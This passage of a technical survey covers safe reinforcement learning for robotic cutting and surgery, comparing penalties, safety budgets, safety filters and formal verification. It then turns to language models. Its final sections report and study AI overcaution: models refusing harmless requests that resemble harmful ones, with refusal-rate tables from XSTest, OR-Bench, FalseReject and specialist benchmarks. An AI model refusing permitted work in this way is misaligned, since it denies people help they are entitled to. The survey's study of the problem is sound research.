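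Their remedy is to add the remaining safety budget z to the observation. It starts at the limit d and changes after every step:

z′ = (z − cost) / γ

γ is the discount factor for safety costs. Without discounting, a cutting agent with a budget of five bad cuts has two left after making three. Unlike the steps-to-cost model, this signal can give the policy information that the current image doesn't contain. But the robot must be able to measure its own violations, even after training.

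Sootla and colleagues tested the signal on a pendulum with a cost for swinging through a forbidden range of angles. With the Lagrangian version of PPO, the agent had trouble learning the task. After they added the budget to the observation, it learned the task and almost never exceeded the average cost limit. Adding the budget also stabilised training with a PID-controlled penalty in a task where a robot had to go around a large hazard.

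In both tasks, costs can build up gradually, so a shrinking budget works as a warning. It's much less useful when the first violation already breaks the limit. Mani and colleagues tested an earlier algorithm with this signal on the pen task and recorded 9,100 drops, the most of any algorithm in the comparison. They suspect this happened because the budget didn't change until the pen had fallen. In the cloth exercise, the agent could tell from the budget how much damage it had already done, but not whether its next snip would be off the line.

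Sootla and colleagues also changed the budget during training, in the opposite direction to a penalty curriculum. In one set of navigation tasks, they started with a strict limit of 10 and loosened it to 25, because lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of violations early in training. This schedule generally reduced safety costs and left returns about the same. But they assumed the agent could solve the task at every budget on the schedule. A strict limit at the start may set off the avoidance loop if a clumsy agent can't yet tell a good cut from a bad one.

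### Distance penalties

When a robot can measure its distance from an obstacle, the designer can base the warning on that distance. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, add up the following penalty over several points on the robot's tool:

penalty = β / (d + ε) if d < d_min, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance from a point to the nearest obstacle, d_min is the warning margin and β sets the size of the penalty. The small number ε prevents division by zero at contact. The penalty rises slowly at first and steeply just before contact. The agent also observes these distances and receives a small separate reward for moving in directions that increase them.

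In one of their two tasks, a robot arm had to lift a bar off a moving conveyor without touching a second bar or the rollers. In the other, it pushed a moving cube past a moving obstacle. Removing the distance-based rewards, while keeping the rest of the method, gave these results over 100 simulated runs:

| Task | Success without distance rewards | With them | Collisions without distance rewards | With them |
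|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a bar | 90% | 98% | 7% | 1% |
| Pushing a cube | 79% | 89% | 12% | 5% |

On a real robot, the rewards increased successful bar removals from six to nine out of ten trials, and reduced collisions from three to one. Ten trials are too few to measure the effect precisely, but it was in the same direction as in simulation. With a simpler method that Haque and colleagues used for comparison, the agent collided in only 3% of the simulated cube runs, but succeeded in only 5% because it kept away from the objects it was supposed to move.

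### The limit in narrow spaces

These tasks left the robot plenty of room. In 95% of the simulated runs, the tool stayed at least 17 millimetres from any obstacle when pushing the cube, and at least 37 millimetres when removing the bar. But a robot following a cutting line may have no position far enough from danger.

In the corridor example, even a perfectly centred blade is only 1 millimetre from either edge. With a warning margin of 1.5 millimetres, the agent pays a penalty at every correct position. For a single point on the blade, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1 millimetres, the penalties are:

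| Distance from the centre | Distance to the nearest edge | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 1 mm | 0.91 |
| 0.5 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.67 |
| 0.9 mm | 0.1 mm | 5.00 |

The warning still encourages the agent to centre the blade, because the penalty is lowest there. But over 100 steps, a perfect cut would collect 91 in penalties, while LapGym's rewards for cutting the path and completing the task add up to 58.5, so the agent would score higher by keeping the scissors away from the cloth.

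Uncertainty about the blade's position makes this worse. Suppose each step of cutting gives the agent a reward of 1, and the blade appears centred but its position has an error of 0.5 millimetres. The warning penalty then averages about 2 per step over the blade's possible positions, so cutting gives a net loss even if the penalty for an actual violation is zero. Shrinking the margin to 0.5 millimetres lowers the average warning penalty to about 1.2, which still exceeds the reward, so the designer would have to reduce β as well.

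Intrinsic fear has the same weakness. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger states for at most a fraction ε of the time, the warnings lower the average reward by at most λε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the distance penalty.) With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. But an agent that cuts correctly is close to a violation almost all the time it is on the line. With ε near 1, the loss could be up to 0.5 per step, half of the highest possible reward.

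Doan and colleagues' encoder depends on a similar assumption, because they count a state as unsafe if one action from it can cause a violation. In the lava grid, the agent moves only in the direction it faces, so it can walk straight through a gap without entering an unsafe state. Scissors can slip sideways at any point on the line, so nearly every cutting position would count as unsafe, and the encoder would have few safe examples of cutting to learn from.

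The reward function could instead penalise the agent only when the warning increases, and reverse the penalty when the warning decreases. LapGym already treats movements towards and away from the path this way. An agent that entered the strip at its centre would then lose 0.91 once instead of at every step. It would still lose reward as soon as it drifted towards an edge, and (ignoring discounting) would get it back by returning to the centre.

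The other way is to add the warning to the agent's observation and leave the reward unchanged. A blade position that carries no penalty can't make cutting unrewarding, however narrow the strip is. For precise work, this is the steps-to-cost model's main advantage over intrinsic fear, though both learn from the states before a violation.

### The violations needed for labels

A learned warning needs examples of what to avoid, and the agent often has to produce them by committing violations. With the steps-to-cost model, the robot hand still dropped the pen 4,797 times during training. Mani and colleagues also had to allow an average of 0.1 drops per episode so that the agents could learn the task. Intrinsic fear can start from a single catastrophe, which provides one danger label for each step in the fear radius, but one example is little evidence of where the boundary between safe and unsafe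 states lies. Sootla and colleagues accept that their method cannot avoid an initial burst of violations unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

Labels from one task can reduce the number of labels needed in another. Mani and colleagues trained a steps-to-cost model on the button task, then used it in the goal task without further training. The agent learned faster and got its violations under the limit sooner than an agent without the model. Training the model further on the goal task improved the final result. Doan and colleagues trained their encoder on a level with one lava crossing, and it also separated safe from unsafe images in levels with two and three crossings. However, their method for checking actions had learned from earlier training on two of the three test levels, so only the hardest level was new to the whole system.

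The designer can label states for a distance penalty without any violations by calculating the distances from the objects' positions. A simulator would allow the same for the cloth. Before the agent makes its first cut, the designer could place the blade at thousands of known positions on both sides of the line, save an image of each, and train a network to estimate the blade's distance from the line using the image. Because the designer chooses the positions, the avoidance loop can't leave the network short of examples near the line. The network's errors on new images would also help the designer estimate the position error, and therefore how large a penalty the agent could tolerate.

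A distance estimator could fail when the robot moves from simulation to the real world, just as success dropped in the tissue-retraction study when real images replaced simulated ones. Haque and colleagues note that their method relies on accurate sensors and does not account for errors in the measured distances. Their robot located the bars using printed markers that a camera can easily recognise, but such markers would rarely be practical in an operation on living tissue.

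## Blocking unsafe actions instead of punishing them

If a robot can estimate how far its blade is from the edge of the line, it can use the estimate to block an unsafe movement before it happens. A component that does this is called a safety filter, and unlike a penalty, it can prevent the first violation. When the policy proposes an action, a model predicts whether that action would cause a violation. If so, the filter substitutes the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe.

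### Finding the nearest safe action

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, describe an early version called a safety layer. It works with a safety signal c, a measurable quantity that has to stay below a limit C. For the scissors, c could be the distance of the blade to the right of the line's centre. The layer predicts how an action a will change the signal:

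c′ ≈ c + g · a

A neural network outputs g from the current state. Each number in g is the effect of one part of the action on the signal. Because the prediction is linear in the action, a short formula gives the nearest safe action:

safe action = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g · a − C) / (g · g))

Suppose the blade is 0.8 millimetres right of the centre, the limit is 1 millimetre, and the policy proposes moving 0.5 millimetres right and 1 millimetre forward. Only the sideways movement affects the signal, so g is (1, 0). The predicted position is 1.3 millimetres, which is 0.3 over the limit, so λ is 0.3 and the layer moves the blade 0.2 millimetres right and 1 millimetre forward. If the proposal had been safe, λ would have been 0 and the layer would have left the action unchanged. A second signal covers the left edge. The formula is exact as long as only one limit restricts the action at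 a time.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, and a moving object can't always stop within a step. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the layer start correcting before the object reaches the limit. In a corridor 1 unit wide, they left a margin of 0.05 on each side, so the agent couldn't freely use a tenth of the width.

### Penalties compared with a safety layer

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball, in one dimension or three, to keep it near a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The only reward was 1,000 for reaching the target. Crossing a boundary ended the episode.

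For comparison, they trained agents without the layer and penalised them for being close to a boundary. The penalty was 1 in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, with ten random seeds each. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width differed between tasks with no clear pattern. The best setting raised returns in the ball tasks, but in the spaceship tasks returns became strongly negative, which was worse than with no penalty. A ship that only kept away from the walls would have scored 0, so excessive caution alone does not explain the negative returns.

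With the layer, no test episode ended in a violation in any task or with any seed. Agents with the layer also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks only they learned to reach the target. Without it, crashes kept ending episodes before the ship could find its only source of reward.

The comparison put penalties at a disadvantage because Dalal and colleagues used a single penalty size for each pair of tasks. A smaller penalty might have done better in the spaceship tasks. The count of zero also leaves out the layer's training data, which came from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary, and with scissors each crossing would spoil a cloth.

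The network learned to predict the signal more accurately when the agent repeated one random action for a whole episode than when it drew a new random action at every step, but the resulting layer performed worse. A designer would therefore have to test the layer itself as well as the network's error on stored data.

### Moving along the boundary

A filter can also turn a movement so that it runs parallel to the boundary. The directions that do this form the boundary's tangent space. If n is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight across the boundary, the projected action is

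a − (n · a) n

If the blade is already at the right edge of the line, a proposed move of 0.5 millimetres right and 1 millimetre forward becomes 1 millimetre forward. On a curved line, the tangent is accurate only for very short movements. At the outer edge of a bend with a radius of 5 millimetres, a straight step of 1 millimetre ends about 0.1 millimetres outside the line.

Robohub's *robot reinforcement learning safety in real world applications* explains ATACOM, a method that gives the agent only safe actions to choose from, so it can explore freely without having its choices corrected afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) applies the method to a real robot playing air hockey. According to the slides of a talk with the same title, the robot succeeded in 86% of attempts in simulation, 12% when the policy first moved to the real table, and 71% after 3,000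 more episodes there, which took about 24 hours. Few designers would let a robot practise for that long without protection. But the method requires a complete model of how the robot moves, and the designer has to express the boundaries as smooth formulas, which is easy for the edge of a table but much harder for a line on a cloth that deforms.

*Learn From Safe Experience* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents safe experience reshaping, a method that first learns the shape of the constraints, so it does not need a formula for them. When the agent proposes an unsafe action, the method projects it onto the tangent space of the learned shape, then trains the policy on the resulting safe experience. This also removes what usually starts the avoidance loop, because the agent's record contains a safe movement instead of a heavily penalised one.

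The experiments compared safe experience reshaping with five other methods on three tasks modelled on surgery, including two-dimensional cutting and the removal of damaged tissue in three dimensions. The other methods included reward penalties and primal-dual methods, which adjust a multiplier during training as the Lagrangian method does. Safe experience reshaping had a lower rate of violations, succeeded more often and learned considerably faster. This is the most direct evidence that projection can beat penalties at cutting. Projection still depends on learning the boundary in the right place. If the learned edge is 0.3 millimetres too far out, the projected movement follows that edge and cuts 0.3 millimetres into the good cloth.

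### Penalising the corrections

A filter can stop the agent from learning from its mistakes. In the safety-layer example, whether the agent proposes to move 0.5 or 5 millimetres to the right, the robot moves 0.2 millimetres. Both proposals earn the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller one. It may keep proposing movements beyond the limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make the robot's movements jerky.

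The usual remedy is a penalty for the correction:

reward = r − α × (size of the correction)²

With α = 1, the penalty is 0.09 for the smaller proposal and 23 for the larger one. The agent receives the penalty before any violation happens, and the penalty for a near miss is small.

*Safety Filtering While Training* compares blocking unsafe actions with ordinary penalties on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. The limits on the drone's position were slightly tighter than the path, so following the path perfectly would have broken them. The filter predicted 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, and checked that the drone could still reach a state from which it could remain safe. It also ensured that each episode began in a state from which it could keep the drone safe. The highest possible return was 250.

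| Training | Return in tests with the filter | Return in tests without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210 | 222 |
| No filter, violation penalty of 1 | 199 | 207 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

Agents with a violation penalty above 1 failed to learn the task. With the filter, varying the correction weight α a thousandfold changed the return by only about 6%. The scales of the penalty and α aren't directly comparable, because α multiplies a squared change in thrust. But the filter makes the weight easier to choose, because it prevents violations during training even if α is too small to deter the agent from proposing unsafe actions.

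Agents trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than agents trained the standard way, although with all the changes each step took five times as long to compute. The researchers also tried Dalal and colleagues' safety layer on this task, but agents trained with it didn't learn. They suspect the drone's many dimensions were the reason. Like Scheikl and colleagues, they found that ending episodes at a violation could prevent learning, in their case when there was no filter.

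Removing the filter after training is risky. At α = 1, the return fell from 214 to 31. At α = 10, the average return didn't change, but it varied widely between tests, and every agent in the comparison broke the limits at least some of the time. By contrast, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* reports that agents trained with a shield, a filter that permits only actions it can show to be safe, remained safe after the researchers switched it off.

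A correction penalty still needs tuning for each task, as the 2025 experiments on action projection showed.

### Learning the limits

Pham, De Magistris and colleagues first built *OptLayer*, which could correct unsafe actions but needed the designer to supply the limits. In their later system, described in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018), a neural network learns the limits while the agent trains.

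For each state, the network outputs a few linear limits on the action, which it learns from examples of safe and unsafe actions. Suppose the current limit allows the blade to move at most 0.3 millimetres to the right. If a movement of 0.5 millimetres was safe, the loss is 0.2 and training moves the limit outwards. If a movement of 0.1 millimetres was unsafe, the loss is also 0.2, but training moves the limit inwards.

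Labelling the examples is harder, because an action can make a crash inevitable several steps before it happens. Pham and colleagues train a second policy only to survive, and start it from states where the outcome is in doubt. If it survives for a set number of steps, the method labels the action that led to that state as safe, along with all earlier actions in that attempt. If it fails repeatedly, the method labels that action and all later ones as unsafe. These labels depend much less on the main agent's skill than those of the steps-to-cost model, which count how many steps the agent took to commit a violation. But the method has to return the agent to chosen states repeatedly, which is easy only in a simulator.

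The learned limits are often wrong early in training, so Pham and colleagues found it useful to apply them only part of the time, with a probability equal to the share of labelled actions that the limits classify correctly. If the limits classify 70% correctly, about 30% of proposed actions go through unfiltered.

They tested the method on agents that had to reach a target among obstacles whose positions changed in every episode. The method reached higher rewards in fewer rounds than PPO alone. It also worked when the policy received only the positions of the agent and the target (and the agent's speed where relevant), while the constraint network received the distances to the obstacles. The policy could then mainly learn how to reach the target. However, they reported only rewards, so the results don't show how many collisions remained.

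Other methods learn the boundary between safe and unsafe actions from different evidence. In SEditor, the framework of Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), one policy proposes actions and a second policy edits them. Neither starts with a safety model, so the agent must explore to learn which actions are unsafe. Fiorino, in a doctoral thesis, trained a Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on sequences of safe expert behaviour and used it to restrict the agent's actions. This prevented unsafe interactions during training in a navigation task where actions had predictable results. Learning from safe examples alone spares the agent from committing violations, but the filter may block safe actions that the experts never took.

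The robot in *Safe Execution of Learned Orientation Skills with Conic Control Barrier Functions* (2024) learned limits on the tilt of a cutting blade from five demonstrations. People then steered the robot, sometimes deliberately trying to push the blade past those limits. A measure of the violations averaged 2.2 without a filter that enforced the limits and was 0 with it. The robot didn't use reinforcement learning, but the result shows that a learned limit can hold when the robot can accurately measure what is being limited, such as the angle of its own tool.

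| Method | Where the boundary comes from |
|---|---|
| Dalal and colleagues | The designer sets the limit, and a network learns how actions affect the signal |
| ATACOM | The designer writes the boundary as a formula |
| *Safety Filtering While Training* | The designer sets the limits and supplies an approximate model with a bound on its error |
| Fan and colleagues | The method learns the shape of the constraints |
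| Pham and colleagues | A network learns from safe and unsafe actions |
| SEditor | A second policy learns through exploration |
| Fiorino | A Transformer learns from safe expert behaviour |

### Checking a policy before use

A designer can check the finished policy for unsafe actions instead of correcting them as they arise. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* for a simulated surgical instrument that lifts fat tissue off a kidney to expose a tumour. One of their rules is that the instrument must not move further towards the spinal column once it reaches the edge of its workspace.

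The algorithm takes a range of possible inputs and calculates the lowest and highest score that the policy could give each action. Suppose the score for moving towards the spine lies between 1 and 4, and the score for staying still lies between 3 and 6. The ranges overlap, so the result is inconclusive, and the algorithm splits the inputs in two and repeats the calculation. In one half, moving might score 1 to 2 and staying still 3 to 4. In the other, moving might score 2.5 to 4 and staying still 5 to 6. Staying still then scores higher in both halves, so the rule against the dangerous movement holds for the whole range. The violation rate is the share of the input range where a rule fails.

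Pore and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty of 1 for collisions and for leaving the workspace, and another without it. The penalty reduced the average violation rate across 11 rules from 27% to 3%. Tumour exposure barely changed, at 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without, so a simple penalty worked well here. The agent received exact positions, because Pore and colleagues assumed that scans taken before the operation had located the organs and the tumour.

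The policy satisfied nine of the 11 rules completely and had an average violation rate of 3%, but the rate was still 24% on the side facing the spinal column. Halfway through training, the penalised policy had an average rate of 39%, higher than that of the finished policy without a penalty.

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That holds only if the instrument enters the unsafe part of the range no more often than that part's size suggests. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the instrument rarely entered the unsafe part.

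This kind of check would be hard to apply to a policy that receives images. Their policy had eight inputs, and halving the range of each one gives 256 combinations. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image has 12,288 inputs, so halving each range gives 2 to the power of 12,288 combinations. The designer would also have to express "the blade is beside the line" as a rule about pixels.

### When the filter can't separate the states

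Filters have the same difficulty with look-alike states as penalties do. In Dalal and colleagues' tasks, the agent received the exact position of the ball or the ship, and the only noise was in the position of the ball's target. But in the two-millimetre corridor, the blade's apparent position has an error. If that error is 0.5 millimetres and the filter treats the apparent position as exact, it permits a cut whenever the blade appears to be inside the strip, and about 20% of those cuts are violations.

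A more careful filter would permit a cut only if the risk of a violation, q, is below some limit δ. The table shows how close to the centre the blade would then have to appear:

| Position error | δ = 1% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 mm | 0.42 mm | 0.59 mm | 0.68 mm |
| 0.5 mm | no cuts permitted | 0.10 mm | 0.35 mm |
| 1 mm | no cuts permitted | no cuts permitted | no cuts permitted |

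A well-trained agent with a penalty of P cuts when q, the probability of a violation, is below g/P, where g is the gain from a cut. The filter applies the same rule with δ in place of g/P. At an error of 0.5 millimetres, a filter with δ = 10% permits exactly the cuts that the agent would make at P = 10g, and 6% of those cuts are violations. If the images are identical and the blade is off the line in a quarter of them, the filter has to permit all the cuts or none, because its constraint model cannot tell safe cuts from unsafe ones either.

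The filter still has practical advantages. The designer can choose an acceptable risk without estimating g. Unless the designer also penalises corrections, a blocked cut gets zero reward instead of −P, so it doesn't lower the agent's estimate of the good cuts next to it.

But a filter that learns its own limits can fall into a version of the avoidance loop. If it blocks a safe cut, nobody finds out that the cut was safe, so the limit stays where it is. Pham and colleagues let some proposals through unfiltered, which provides the missing evidence but also leads to more violations.

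The drone experiments suggest how a filter performs with less reliable information. To prepare for flights with a real drone, the researchers added noise to the observations and varied the simulated physics. Violations during filtered training rose from about 0.2% of steps to between 2.7% and 11.9%, depending on α. Training without the filter, using a violation penalty of 1, gave 14.3%. The rise may not be due to noise alone, because the filter also used a simpler model of the drone. It allowed for an error of 0.05, but the largest error the researchers measured was 0.13.

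Surgical monitoring involves the same trade-off between missed violations and false alarms. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) explains that limits should be tight enough to catch failures, but not so tight that noise in a safe movement triggers an alarm. Its monitor mainly checked the position of the instruments and the angle of the grasper. For tying knots, though, the force on the thread was crucial, because too little leaves the knot loose and too much snaps the thread. Adjusting the position limits would not make up for a missing force sensor.

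In a simulator, the filter can use information that the policy lacks. If it received the blade's exact position, it could block every bad cut during training, even if safe and unsafe cuts looked identical in the images. On real cloth, the filter would have to rely on the camera, as the policy does. The drone results also suggest that a policy trained with a filter may do badly without one.

The robot can also hand control to a person when it is unsure. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, from *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025). It runs several policies and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When the disagreement exceeds a set threshold, the surgeon takes over. They report almost no violations, even in conditions unlike those in training.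 Such methods are still rare. Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations in fewer than 3% of applied studies.

Disagreement between policies is a good sign of an unfamiliar situation, but it may not occur when an image is familiar but ambiguous. If the blade is off the line in a quarter of the cases that produce a certain image, several policies trained on many such cases could all learn to cut. They would be wrong a quarter of the time, and the surgeon would get no warning because the policies agree. To catch these cases, the system would have to estimate the risk q directly and hand over control when q is too high, even if all the policies agree.

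## Language models and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A chatbot faces a choice similar to the scissors agent's. The request is its observation, harmful help is the violation, and refusing is the safe inaction, like holding the jaws open. Training that penalises harmful answers can therefore also teach a model to refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

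### Requests that share words but not intent

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" changes few words but produces a request that a model should refuse. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, 25 for each of ten kinds of resemblance. Some contain a word with two meanings, such as "coke", while others ask about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. It also contains 200 harmful counterparts, made with small edits to the harmless questions, to expose models that answer everything.

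They labelled the replies by hand. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 22%, for example by objecting and then answering. Without its original system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it fully refused only 14%. A small Mistral model fully refused fewer than 1%, but it complied with even the most unsafe requests. Adding safety instructions made it safer and raised its full refusals of harmless questions to about 10%.

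Llama 2 did worst on questions that were safe only because of their setting, fully refusing 24 out of 25. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it replied that it couldn't give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the game, so the model had detected the detail that made the question harmless. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. An image network makes a similar error when it represents two visibly different images as nearly the same.

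Hand-written questions are slow to produce, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A model with few safety restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each as five harmless ones. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were harmless, and 80,000 passed. The hard set contains about 1,300 prompts that at least three leading models refused. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests for comparison.

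The researchers estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are still harmful. The share could be higher in the hard set, because models are more likely to refuse requests that really are harmful. A perfect model might therefore refuse some prompts in the hard set.

Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. We'd expect this if the models were about equally good at judging risk but differed in how much risk they accepted. A model that was better at telling the requests apart would refuse more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones.

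### Rates for recent models

In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on these tests and several others, including FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench, a set of harmful ones. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models agreed that it was one.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | OR-Bench hard set, harmless | FalseReject, harmless | HarmBench, harmful |
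|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, written refusals only | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

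XSTest is now close to solved, so models can learn to separate most requests that differ in a visible detail. The questions have been public since 2023, though, so some models may also have trained on them. The other two sets of harmless prompts are still difficult. Models that refuse more of the OR-Bench hard set also tend to refuse more of HarmBench. The rank correlation is again 0.89 when Opus 5's blocked requests are included, but six models are too few for this to be strong evidence.

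A low refusal rate on HarmBench doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave harmful help, because the judges could also label a reply as partial. The table leaves out the much rarer blocks for models other than Opus 5.

The two rows for Opus 5 differ because a separate classifier stops some requests before or during the model's reply. Like a safety filter on a robot, it has difficulty distinguishing safe cases from unsafe ones that look similar. It accounted for half of Opus 5's refusals in Jordan's tests and nearly three quarters of those on the OR-Bench hard set. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes Opus 5 as having among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That description fits the refusals the model writes itself, but not the total a user encounters.

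The rate also depends heavily on the requests. In Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused only 0.08% of the company's own set of harmless requests. In specialist fields, the rates can be hundreds of times higher:

- In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the attempts at harmless biology research prompts. There were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, but rewording them never brought the rate below 83%.
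- *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that blocks left only six of Fable 5's responses to score on a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Three other models refused none of the cases.
- In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 41%. The rate fell from 64% for Opus 5 to 41% for Opus 5.5.

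Making a model stricter can still make it refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones.

### Likelihood displacement

Training against one answer can also make a good answer less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt and increases the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

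Both probabilities can fall while that ratio rises. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer 50% of the time and the rejected answer 40% of the time. If training lowers these to 30% and 10%, the preferred answer goes from 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one to three times as likely. This is an improvement by DPO's measure. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 10% to 60%, and the training pair doesn't determine whether those answers are any good.

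Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred answer's probability. It can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

The cause is similarity inside the network. As the model processes an answer, it computes a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, at each position. Let a be the sum of these lists for the preferred answer and b the sum for the other one. The researchers score each pair by

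similarity = a · b − a · a

With a = (3, 1) and b = (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. With b = (−1, 2), it is −1 − 10 = −11. On two preference datasets, training on the pairs with the highest scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers most. The number of characters or words the answers shared didn't predict this drop, so answers with different wording can still be similar enough inside the network to cause it.

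The researchers then tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not. When only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and a second model picked the better one. Most of the preference pairs used in DPO therefore trained the models to prefer one refusal to another.

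| Model | Refusal rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Training meant only to improve refusals made both models comply with more unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests the models hadn't been trained on. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

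The experiment used preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in online reinforcement learning a model keeps producing new answers and receiving rewards for them. The training also lowered the probability of refusals, which is the opposite of over-refusal. The same mechanism could make a model refuse harmless requests if training against a harmful answer lowered the probability of a similar harmless one, but the experiment didn't test this.

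### Learning only from wrong answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. The researchers trained models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its wrong ones. The score was how often at least one of k attempts at a problem was correct. A high score with many attempts requires variety, because repeating one wrong solution 256 times doesn't help.

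These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on a standard set of maths problems:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| PPO, with both kinds of answer | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |

Training with penalties alone improved the model's first attempts almost as much as PPO did, without reducing the number of problems it could eventually solve. Training only on correct answers made it repeat solutions it had already found.

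This follows from the update rule. Suppose that, partway through a solution, the model writes "6" with probability 0.5, "7" with probability 0.4 and "2" with probability 0.1. It writes "6", and the final answer is wrong. The penalty changes the network's score for "6" in proportion to −0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.25. The other two scores rise in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "7" and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for "2". With a step size of 1, the probability of "6" falls to about 0.4 and that of "7" rises to about 0.5, while that of "2" barely changes. The lost probability goes mostly to alternatives that were already likely, which helps if the model is already good at maths.

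This calculation adjusts each score separately, but in a real network the scores share parameters, so a penalty can also lower the scores of similar answers. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a mild form of displacement in online reinforcement learning with GRPO. After a single update, the probability of some correct answers barely rose or even fell. This happened most often when the wrong answers were nearly right. For example, one wrong answer listed the odd primes below 30 but left out the last one, so most of the penalised steps were correct.

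Removing the penalties altogether lowered average accuracy on five maths tests from 41.1% to 39.8%, but removing them only from the parts of wrong answers that most resembled correct ones raised it to 41.9%. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model substantially more than random wrong answers do. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that when models use tools during training, displacement could build up until training collapsed.

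The two results are compatible because Razin and colleagues tracked the probability of particular answers, while Zhu and colleagues counted any correct solution. Probability could therefore move from one correct solution to another without affecting Zhu and colleagues' scores. Their model also kept producing new answers during training, so it was no longer penalised for a mistake once it stopped making it, whereas training on a fixed dataset penalises the same rejected answer on every pass. Even so, performance declined when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of updates. Most of the evidence also comes from one family of models that was already strong at maths.

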